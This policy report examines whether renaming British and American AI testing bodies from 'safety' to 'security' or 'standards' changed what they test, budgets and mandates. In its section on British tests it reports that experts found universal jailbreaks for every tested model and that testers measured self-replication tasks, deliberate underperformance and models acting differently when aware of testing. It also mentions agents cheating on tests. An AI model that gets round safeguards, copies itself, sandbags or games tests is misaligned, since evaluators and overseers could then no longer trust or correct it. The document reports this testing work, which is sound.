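# Do different official words for AI safety and security mean different government tests?

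## What is in dispute about the words "AI safety" and "AI security"?

Several governments run bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain opened the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore and others followed. These bodies mainly evaluate models, which means running structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Some of this is pre-deployment testing, done before the developer releases the model. Most of the early bodies had "safety" in their names. The British government changed "safety" to "security" in February 2025, the American government dropped "safety" four months later, and an international network of such bodies dropped it that December. People disagree about whether the tests changed along with the names. This matters because a government that wants to rely on another's test result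 has to know what the other was testing for.

### Accident and attack

In ordinary English, safety means protection from accidents or faults, and security means protection from people who intend harm. At an airport, checking a plane's wing for cracks is safety work, while searching bags is security work. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment on the British renaming, draws much the same distinction.

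Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, base the distinction in AI on intent. They define a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, and a secure system as one that withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental errors. It doesn't protect against an adversary, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two problems call for different tools, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other, since a self-driving car, for example, may drive well and still be open to hackers.

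The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and adopt another word, *anbao*, for security.

The English distinction is least helpful for misuse risk, where government testers do much of their work. Misuse risk is the danger that people use a model to do harm, for instance in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. Suppose a would-be poisoner gets useful chemistry advice from a chatbot. The chatbot hasn't malfunctioned, and nobody has attacked it. Judged by intent, the case leans towards security, because somebody means harm. But Zhao also cites a rule of thumb from the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby that makes it a safety problem. Under that rule, safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do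 to the system.

Specialists also use the terms inconsistently. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under "safety". The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the question of whether models raise the risk of cyberattacks under "AI security", and notes that some people now stretch the term to cover AI's role in national security strategy.

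So a government can test whether a model helps with bioweapons under either word. The words differ more on other risks. A model that malfunctions while running an electricity grid is a safety problem, even though nobody intends harm. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a security problem, and it can happen when the model is working properly. If a renaming has changed what a government tests, the change is more likely to appear in tests for grid malfunctions than in tests for help with bioweapons.

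### Who tests, and under what name

| Body | Name at founding | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute (AISI), November 2023 | AI Security Institute (still AISI), since 14 February 2025 |
| US centre, at the standards agency NIST | AI Safety Institute, until June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025 to autumn 2026; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since autumn 2026 |
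| Canadian institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute (also CAISI), November 2024 | None |
| EU body | AI Office of the European Commission, 2024 | None |
| Chinese body, a network of existing research institutions | China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 (*anquan* in Chinese) | None |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, November 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, since December 2025 |

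Only Britain replaced "safety" with "security". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the latest American name followed that order.

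The international network began with ten members, including the European Commission but not China (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It has since dropped "safety" from its name (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*), and UKTN (2025) reports that the change reflects a priority on the science of measurement. The network has also run joint exercises in which several members test the same models and compare methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three of these exercises, the last in July 2025, and found none published since.

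Not every government has switched from "safety" to "security". As of October 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) still refers to the "Canadian AI Safety Institute" and commits it to cooperating with the British AI Security Institute. The Australian government also chose "safety" for the new AI safety institute it planned to open in the first half of 2026.

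### What each side holds

People who think the difference in words is cosmetic can cite the officials in charge. In the UK government's press release of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promises that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, says its focus has been on security "from the start". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie similarly says that the American body's core mission continues under the new name it received in 2025.

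Ministers and chairmen tend to say such things, so the work itself is better evidence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US centre. The two announced their partnership in February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and the centre had been renamed twice by the time the questions came out in October 2026. In Britain, the institute's present mission statement, on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is about understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI" and doesn't use "safety" or "security" except in the institute's name.

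Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) shows that American officials were still planning a name with "safety" in it days before the announcement of June 2025. An early draft of the press release gave the body largely its old duties. Since the word was dropped so late, it probably did not determine much of the mandate.

Those who consider the difference in wording cosmetic argue that whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent does not depend on the name of the office testing it. They expect the same staff to test for this with the same tools under either name, and they say critics should have to identify a test that has stopped.

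The opposing view is that the words influence priorities, funding and the standard for passing. The Center for AI Policy grants that a name change can be just a name change, but argues that the British one came with a narrower focus on harms that have a clear perpetrator. It compares focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not about its condition. In comments carried by the news site UKAuthority, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw a pivot from "safety" towards "national security". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further, arguing that the rebranding removed civil society's concerns from the AI Security Institute's scope.

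Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is concerned about the standard for passing. She fears that "under the banner of security" officials will give models superficial scrutiny and clear them for defence use too early. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that safety depends on context, so engineers have to assess a particular system for a particular use. AI companies propose to replace that assessment with broad "capabilities evaluations", even for military systems. A government that accepts the replacement has lowered its standard, even if its list of risks stays the same.

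The claim about money is weaker. Lin and colleagues expect a clear distinction to help funders direct their resources, which is plausible, but budgets do not match the names in any simple way. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Neither body has "safety" in its name. Canada's institute kept the word, and Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports C$50 million to expand it.

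Observers disagree about whether the British name change narrowed or broadened the institute's mandate. Critics see a narrowing, but an entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes a broader mandate that adds cyber threats and adversarial uses to the original safety work. A written statement to Parliament by Kyle (2025) gives some support to both readings, because it sets aside bias and free speech but still includes possible risks from "the models themselves". Since informed people read the name in opposite ways, it is a poor guide to what the institute tests.

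### Unrelated, sign or cause

Part of the quarrel comes from running together different ways in which a label can relate to testing.

The label may have no relation to the tests. The American order on "super intelligence" seems to be a clear example. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, at least until the president's science adviser drafts a new definition for Congress.

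Or the label may reflect a decision that a minister has already made about what the institute is for. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, interprets the changes this way. It grants that each had its own cause, but sees a common move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release as the main public frame. Kyle's account also fits this view, since he told Parliament that the new name "better reflects" priorities the team had always had. If the label only reflects a decision, restoring the old name would not change the tests.

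The remaining possibility is that the label leads to later decisions that nobody made when it was chosen. Drawing on Bowker and Star's work on classification, Zhao argues that once a category enters an organisation's forms and checklists, it shapes what staff notice and record. For example, a researcher at a "security" institute might propose a study of models that fail with no attacker involved. A reviewer might ask what this has to do with security, and the money might go to a cyber project, even though no minister had ruled the study out. However, Zhao argues from examples of engineering practice and does not measure how often leaving out a word causes people to miss a hazard.

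Dated lists of tests from before and after each renaming, together with the documents that record why the lists changed, would help show whether the new name caused a change in testing, was a sign of one, or had no relation to it. If the lists match, the name had no relation to the tests. If they differ because of a mandate or budget decision made before the renaming, the name was a sign of that change. The name was a cause only if the tests changed after the renaming and the records show people citing the word when they accepted or refused work. It would also help to find a body with a similar mandate that kept the old name and whose tests did not change.

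Timing can rule out some causes. Congress began asking in August 2026 why the US centre had stopped publishing its reports on certain AI systems, according to ABC News. The name CAISSI came in the autumn, so it cannot have caused the centre to stop publishing. It is much harder to establish a cause from timing, because other things change at the same time. Models have become far better at hacking since 2023, and any sensible tester would run more cyber tests now under any name.

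### The four parts of testing practice

"The tests continue" can mean several things, because testing practice has four parts: scope (which risks the government tests for), method (how it tests), pass criterion (what result a model must reach, or stay below, to be accepted) and consequence (what follows from the result).

Two government institutes could have the same name and run the same test, yet differ in whether the result can stop a model's release. DualChem, a test from Scale AI and the US centre, has 600 questions on chemistry with both good and bad uses. FedScoop reports that the best models get about 67% of them right, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the policy decisions belong to the government. Two imaginary states that both worry about chemical weapons could use DualChem and get that same score for a model. In one state, the institute sends the score to the developer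 as advice, and the developer releases the model. The other state bars any model that scores above 60% until the developer proves that its safeguards block dangerous answers.

Defenders of the cosmetic view sometimes point to method but mostly to scope, since scope is the easiest part to see. NIST's public *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Khlaaf's complaint is about the pass criterion, which outsiders can seldom check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. Both sides could therefore be right about the same institute, because it might still run every test it ran before but require less to pass them.

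The four parts also matter for mutual recognition, an arrangement under which one state accepts test results or certificates issued in another. A state that accepts only a foreign score has to trust the scope and method of the test, while one that accepts a foreign certificate also accepts the pass criterion. The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 provides for exchanges on evaluation methods and work on standards that would enable "recognition" of good security practices, but it does not yet go as far as accepting each other's verdicts.

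## Did British testing change when the institute dropped "safety" from its name?

The British renaming is the easiest to check because the government set out in November 2023 what the institute would test, and the institute published two years of results in December 2025, ten months after the name changed. Most of the testing continued and much of it expanded, including work that has little to do with security in the ordinary sense. But the list of priorities no longer included bias, and it now included crime such as fraud.

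### What the minister announced

Peter Kyle announced the new name at a yearly gathering of defence and foreign policy officials. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name matched what most people would expect the institute to do.

He gave a muddled message on continuity, promising both unchanged work and a "renewed focus" in one sentence of the UK government press release. A government spokesperson, quoted in SC UK's *More Than a Name*, called the mandate "now crystal clear", which suggests that something about it had changed.

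The government was also inconsistent about what the institute would not work on. According to the press release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which reads like a decision about future work. Ten days later, in the written statement to Parliament, the UK government used the present tense, saying that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. If that was already true, the renaming did not stop any work on those topics. In a letter of the same day to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

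The additions are easier to identify. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study crimes such as the making of child sexual abuse images. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. It has since followed that instruction by publishing cyber results for Chinese open-weight models. The partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, may have been less new than it looked. The press release described it as still to come, but in his letter ten days later, Kyle wrote that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory.

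He also kept loss of human control as a subject, though it fits badly under the new name because it can happen without anyone attacking a system. He told the Munich audience that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic.

### The tests before and after

The baseline is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute until 2026. It says that "both AI safety and security are in scope" and lists four areas planned for early evaluations: abilities that would help an attacker, harms to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The best source for tests the institute actually ran under its old name is the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from the weeks before the Seoul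 summit of May 2024. It describes an exercise that April covering cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems.

Most of the evidence for the later period comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 models.

| Risk | Under "safety" | Under "security" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tests in April 2024 | Harder tasks, simulated networks | Grew |
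| Chemistry and biology | Tests in April 2024 | Laboratory studies, questions with images | Grew |
| Safeguards | Tests in April 2024 | Timed attacks by experts | Grew |
| Loss of control, alignment | Tests of autonomous systems in April 2024 | Self-replication tasks, detection of deliberate underperformance, a large grant fund | Grew |
| Persuasion | Planned in 2023 | Study with over 76,000 participants | Grew |
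| Emotional dependence | "Psychological impacts" planned in 2023 | Surveys and trials | Began or grew |
| Fraud, child abuse images | Not in the 2023 plan | Criminal misuse team | Began |
| Bias, discrimination | Planned in 2023 | Ruled out by ministers | Stopped as a priority |
| Privacy | Planned in 2023 | No section in the Trends Report | Unclear |

The comparison is harder than it looks in the table. The charts in the Trends Report date each result by the model's release, and they include models from 2022, before the institute existed. So an unbroken line from 2023 to 2025 doesn't prove that anyone was running the test in 2023. The public record from before the renaming is also thin, because the institute shared its results mainly with government and the companies until December 2025, as it acknowledges in its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

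Cyber testing continued after the name change. The institute grades its tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them. Models from late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of the tasks at apprentice level (one to three years in the job). By late 2025 the best models averaged 50%, and one had completed tasks that usually require ten years' experience. The institute also tests models in simulated computer networks, where an attack has to succeed in several stages. Models' progress at hacking is enough to explain the growth in testing. An incident in August 2026 also changed the conditions of the institute's cyber tests, though its name stayed the same.

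The chemistry and biology work has moved from question sets towards the laboratory. In one experiment, people with no scientific background had to write a protocol, or set of lab instructions, for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one as those who had only the internet. Testers also tried selected AI-written protocols in a real laboratory, to check whether good scores on paper matched results in practice. The institute expects to measure next how far AI speeds up scientific research in general, which has little to do with security.

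To test safeguards, the institute's experts pose as attackers and try to get models to give answers they should refuse. They have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they have tested. Kyle had already told the Munich conference that every model was vulnerable. The later results also give the expert time required, which was 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

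Work on loss of control also grew, although this is where the narrower name should have had an effect if it had one anywhere. In 2023 DSIT had listed models' ability to copy themselves among the things to test. The institute developed a benchmark for this, RepliBench, in 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review*, by its director (Beaumont, 2025). The benchmark's 20 tasks include buying computing power and getting past a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of the tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The tasks are simplified, and the institute thinks current models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

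In the same year its researchers worked on ways to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They searched more than 2,700 transcripts of the institute's own test runs for unprompted reasoning about sandbagging and found none, though a few models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

The grants follow the same pattern. Before the renaming, the institute launched a programme for "systemic AI safety" worth £4 million at first and £8.5 million in all, with up to £200,000 for each project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The first fund under the new name offered the same maximum per project. Its total was smaller, at £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new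 Challenge Fund* lists "oversight and control" among the fund's subjects, alongside misuse.

The institute then opened a much bigger fund for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) gives the total as over £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million. Several funders contributed, so not all of this is the institute's money. The largest of these funds was for a classic safety topic, and it opened within months of the institute dropping "safety" from its name. In a later House of Lords debate, reported by Westminster Brief, the government said it was supporting the alignment work "in particular".

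### Persuasion as a test case

The institute's first paper in *Science*, which Beaumont counts among the achievements of 2025, studied how chatbots change people's minds. That isn't security work in the narrow sense of preventing break-ins. The researchers measured people's attitudes on political issues before and after they discussed those issues with a model. Larger models changed people's minds more. Extra training aimed at persuasion had a bigger effect than size, and with it small open models could rival much larger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

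In separate work, the institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. It also ran an experiment in which chatbots raised belief in accurate information, and lowered belief in misinformation, by almost the same amount as ordinary internet searches did.

The institute's persuasion research could count as security work, since a hostile state might turn a persuasive model on British voters, and Kyle did speak of protecting "democratic values" from people who would use AI against them. Its work on emotional dependence doesn't fit that argument, because people can become dependent on AI without any enemy being involved. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so every day. Researchers also followed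 an online forum for users of the companion service CharacterAI during an outage. Posting rose to more than 30 times its usual rate, and many users described anxiety, lost sleep and other signs of withdrawal.

Zhao's argument about categories suggests that the word "security" would squeeze out studies with no attacker in them. If it had, this study should have been among the first to go. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* wrongly reported in February 2025 that the institute would now devote itself to countering cyber threats. By May, according to the industry trade body techUK (2025), the institute's research agenda included human control, social disruption and the manipulation of opinion.

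The timing weakens the case a little. The voter survey concerned an election in July 2024, so some of this research probably began under the old name, and the new name might take more than ten months to discourage new proposals. But the AI Security Institute has shown no sign so far of retreating from this research. In June 2026 it still listed "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its research areas, next to alignment and control.

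### Bias out, crime in

Bias is the only line of work that ministers clearly ended, though it may never have properly started. In 2023 DSIT planned to test for "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination", and it suggested that the institute might build tools to search training data for bias. But bias was not among the four areas in the April 2024 exercise, and the Trends Report has no section on it. The institute may still have tested for bias, since that was only one exercise and most results stayed private, but there is little to suggest that bias was ever a large part of its work. It's unclear how much testing stopped when ministers dropped this stated priority.

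The new name can't have caused that decision, since Kyle announced the two together. DSIT had also listed privacy harms alongside bias in 2023, and the Trends Report has no section on either, although neither Kyle's speech nor his statement ruled out privacy harms. The subject may have faded without anyone deciding to end it. The report, which the institute calls a snapshot, might equally have just left it out.

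The announcement about crime is clear, but the results are hard to find. DSIT's 2023 plan mentioned "cyber-criminality" but neither fraud nor child abuse images, so the criminal misuse team did widen the scope. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering a parliamentary question for the UK government, listed criminal misuse among the institute's research subjects. The Trends Report, published two months later, had no chapter on it. The June 2026 list of research areas also leaves it out, but that list gives only examples and omits chemistry and biology too, so little can be concluded from the omission. In any case, the institute is unlikely to publish its work on child abuse images in detail.

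The MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Her complaint is mainly about what follows from a test, which the renaming did not change. In 2023 DSIT wrote that the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Kyle told the Munich audience that its testing was "not a barrier to market access". The institute has no legal power to demand models or block their release.

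### Money and staff

| Financial year | Planned budget | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | Not stated | More than 30 (May 2024) |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | More than 100 |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | More than 100 (June 2026) |

The timing of the institute's budget follows the Treasury's calendar. DSIT (2025) published the £66 million allocation for 2025/26 in April, seven weeks after the renaming, but a later DSIT memorandum records that the government had confirmed the department's overall settlement on 30 October 2024. DSIT called the £66 million "continued investment" but gave no figure for the year before, so the allocation doesn't show whether the institute's funding rose or fell in the year it changed its name.

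The next change came with the Spending Review of June 2025, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports £240 million for the institute. DSIT (2025), in plans published that October, spread this evenly over four years, a 9% cut from 2025/26 before inflation. Over the same period, the department expected its total research budget to grow in real terms. According to a footnote, the institute's money is "to maintain current operations". Neither set of plans shows separate money for the criminal misuse team or extra money for the ministers' renewed focus.

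In June 2026, the institute's website still gave its funding as £66 million a year, which doesn't match the plan. The plan may not last, because the government decided in July 2026 to break up DSIT. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which works directly for the prime minister. The institute kept its name, though this change is arguably bigger than the one in 2025.

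The institute's technical staff grew over a period that includes the renaming, but the figures are too far apart to date the growth closely. The technical team had more than 30 researchers in May 2024. DSIT (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, reports that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff.

### The critics and the institute's record

Khlaaf also demanded that safety-critical evaluation be independent and "insulated from industry partnerships". She was thinking of defence, where a model's weaknesses endanger the state, for instance if an adversary extracts sensitive data from it. The government offered no such insulation. On the day it renamed the institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to use AI in public services and to help the economy grow.

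Beaumont answers that developers keep working with the institute because its evaluations are rigorous, and he cites joint exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic that found dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute's published findings are also unflattering to the companies. It reported breaking the safeguards of every system it tested, which an institute that went easy on developers would not do.

The charge of superficial scrutiny therefore looks weak on misuse. It is harder to dismiss for any single model, because the Trends Report names no models or companies, so outsiders can't check whether one of them was tested only lightly. The report's tests also don't examine a model inside a particular military system, which is the sort of evaluation Khlaaf's argument calls for.

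Beaumont's account gives some support to critics who see a narrower mandate. He wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name", which doesn't fit well with Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change. But Beaumont had joined only a few months before, so his account is weak evidence of what the institute did earlier, and his list of the year's achievements includes both the persuasion study and the self-replication benchmark.

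The institute's remit may matter more for work it hasn't yet taken on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the institute to help build up the British firms that check AI systems for customers. They say this would take it beyond "its current remit as a security research body" and would need a deliberate political decision. They are outsiders who admire the institute and want it to do this work, so their paper doesn't show that an official has turned down a project because it wasn't "security".

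## Did American testing change with the renamings of 2025 and 2026?

The United States has renamed its testing centre twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed its name and mandate together. The centre's priorities changed, but it went on testing for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and Congress gave it about as much money as before. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre took a new name but kept its duties. Very little has changed so far since the second renaming, which suggests that new words alone are not enough to change testing.

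### Three mandates

The original institute had a broad remit. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a summary of the institute's strategy by ANSI, the body that coordinates American standards, lists risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. According to NIST, one of the strategy's two principles was that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". In March 2024, the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke about watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can recognise it, and about reducing the risks of models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

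In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce gave the centre six duties. NIST's page for the centre listed the same six in autumn 2026.

| Subject | Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | National security, public safety, individual rights | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Same as 2025 | Narrowed in 2025 |
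| Access to developers' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Same as 2025 | Kept |
| Work with other agencies | Joint task force from November 2024 | Coordination of test methods and tests | Same as 2025 | Kept |
| Watermarking | A priority of the director | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Dropped in 2025 |
| Adversaries' systems | Not a stated aim | Capabilities, security flaws, backdoors, "malign foreign influence" | Same as 2025 | Added in 2025 |
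| Economic rivalry | Not a stated aim | Adoption of foreign systems, state of international competition | Same as 2025 | Added in 2025 |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with allies | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation, American dominance of standards | Same as 2025 | Redirected in 2025 |

The six duties don't mention individual rights, and the word "safety" doesn't appear in them. British ministers similarly dropped bias as a priority. In both countries, it is hard to tell how many tests ended as a result. NIST's list of the centre's publications has few items from before June 2025. They cover guidelines, a joint test with Britain, the international network and national security, and none is clearly about rights.

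"Demonstrable risks" may only mean that the centre should prefer hazards it can measure, and the words "such as" leave the list open. But the phrase could also discourage work on loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" by models only in adversaries' systems. An American model that hid things from its testers would fall within the six duties only if officials considered it a national security risk.

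The centre's work on adversaries' systems has included tests of several Chinese models since 2025. Its duty to resist foreign regulation, which Nextgov identifies as new, isn't a testing duty, but it gives the centre an interest in what its own tests find. Because the centre has to argue abroad against rules for American models, it would find it awkward to publish a result that supports such rules. A foreign government that wanted to rely on its findings would have reason to worry about this, however good the tests were. The older institute also had commercial aims, since it had talked to allied governments about a level playing field for companies.

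Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie thought the core mission was the same despite the new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece written the day after the announcement, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory. Lutnick had complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would stay secure to "our national security standards". Most of the testing duties did stay the same, as MacKenzie suggested, but Lutnick described their purposes differently, as Carvao observed.

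### The draft that kept "safety"

Days before the announcement, the administration still planned to call the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, Axios reported. A draft press release, seen by only one of Axios's sources, left the institute's duties largely unchanged, including its international work. The institute was in a weak position by then, having narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, and played no part in the AI summit in Paris earlier that year.

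The draft doesn't show when officials wrote the new duties. One person described it as "largely" unchanged, but that description would also fit the mandate Lutnick published, which kept most of the testing. If the draft already included the duties on foreign regulation and adversaries' systems, they would have gone ahead under the word "safety". If it didn't, officials added them in the same few days that they removed the word, probably because of a single decision about the centre's purpose. In either case, the new word probably didn't cause the new duties.

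### Testing after June 2025

The clearest case of continuity is a task force that the institute set up under its first name. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, in November 2024, with the institute as chair. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to work together on developing test methods and running risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

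In a note added to the announcement in May 2026, NIST said that TRAINS had continued to expand under CAISI and now included participants from more than ten agencies. The growth is hard to measure because the 2024 list mixes whole departments with agencies inside them, but the task force plainly continued after the renaming. Its creation also shows that national security was a main subject of American testing at least half a year before anyone removed the word "safety".

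The centre was also still testing frontier models in July 2026, as it had under President Biden, according to two people who knew its current role and spoke to the news site Transformer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* mentions that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, is the centre's "head of AI safety". He held that title more than a year after "safety" was removed from the centre's name.

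The centre's publications support the same conclusion. The old institute and its British counterpart tested a model together before its release, and NIST lists another joint project by the two bodies from 2026. In a statistics guide written under the name CAISI, the centre advises evaluators to use an explicit statistical model to analyse their results. The centre has also written about cheating on tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. An agent can cheat with no attacker involved, so the topic would also have suited a safety institute. The list of publications doesn't reliably show the total amount of testing, because it has few results for American models and the administration temporarily stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

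What the centre puts first did change. A presentation by its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, in NIST (2026), gives five "focus areas":

- the adoption of AI throughout the American economy
- an international environment that favours American AI
- competition with China
- the secure deployment of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

Only the last two are mainly about risk, and neither mentions people using an American model to do harm. The centre has also agreed to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, so that agencies can test AI when they buy it. A presentation is weak evidence of how testers spend their time, and TRAINS was growing in the same months. But the institute's stated purpose in 2024 was safety, and it now introduces itself with adoption and competition. "Standards and innovation"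 describes those aims fairly well, so the name looks like a sign of a decision Lutnick had already made.

NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which had more than 280 member organisations in December 2024 according to the wiki EA Crux Project, kept "safety" in its name for longer. NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium only in 2026, and announced at the same time that the group would keep some of its work but change its scope, FedScoop reported. Because the name and scope changed together, their effects can't be separated in this case either.

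### Money, staff and leaders

The budget changed little when "safety" was dropped from the name. The institute began with $10 million in March 2024, by EA Crux Project's figures, and Transformer reports that Congress appropriated $10 million for the centre in 2026. The centre also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology, which brings the year's total to about $15 million. The loan explains why some reports give a higher budget than the $10 million reported by ABC News.

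The centre's work has grown faster than its funding. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year for the work related to "AI readiness" in the administration's AI Action Plan. Britain's institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the centre found. The centre may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings privately.

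Two bills in Congress could raise the budget. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for the centre. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise only $20 million because of a House ceiling on new spending. It would also write the centre's duties into law. No statute sets them out now, which is partly why a secretary could replace the centre's name and mandate with one announcement.

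The leadership has been far less steady than the budget. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of the centre. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned about three months later. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes a Commerce official as saying that Fall's appointment was always temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. The centre was called CAISI throughout these changes.

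In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The plan emerged two weeks after the order on "Super Intelligence", but the two may be unconnected. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre six months earlier, before anyone had publicly proposed the new name.

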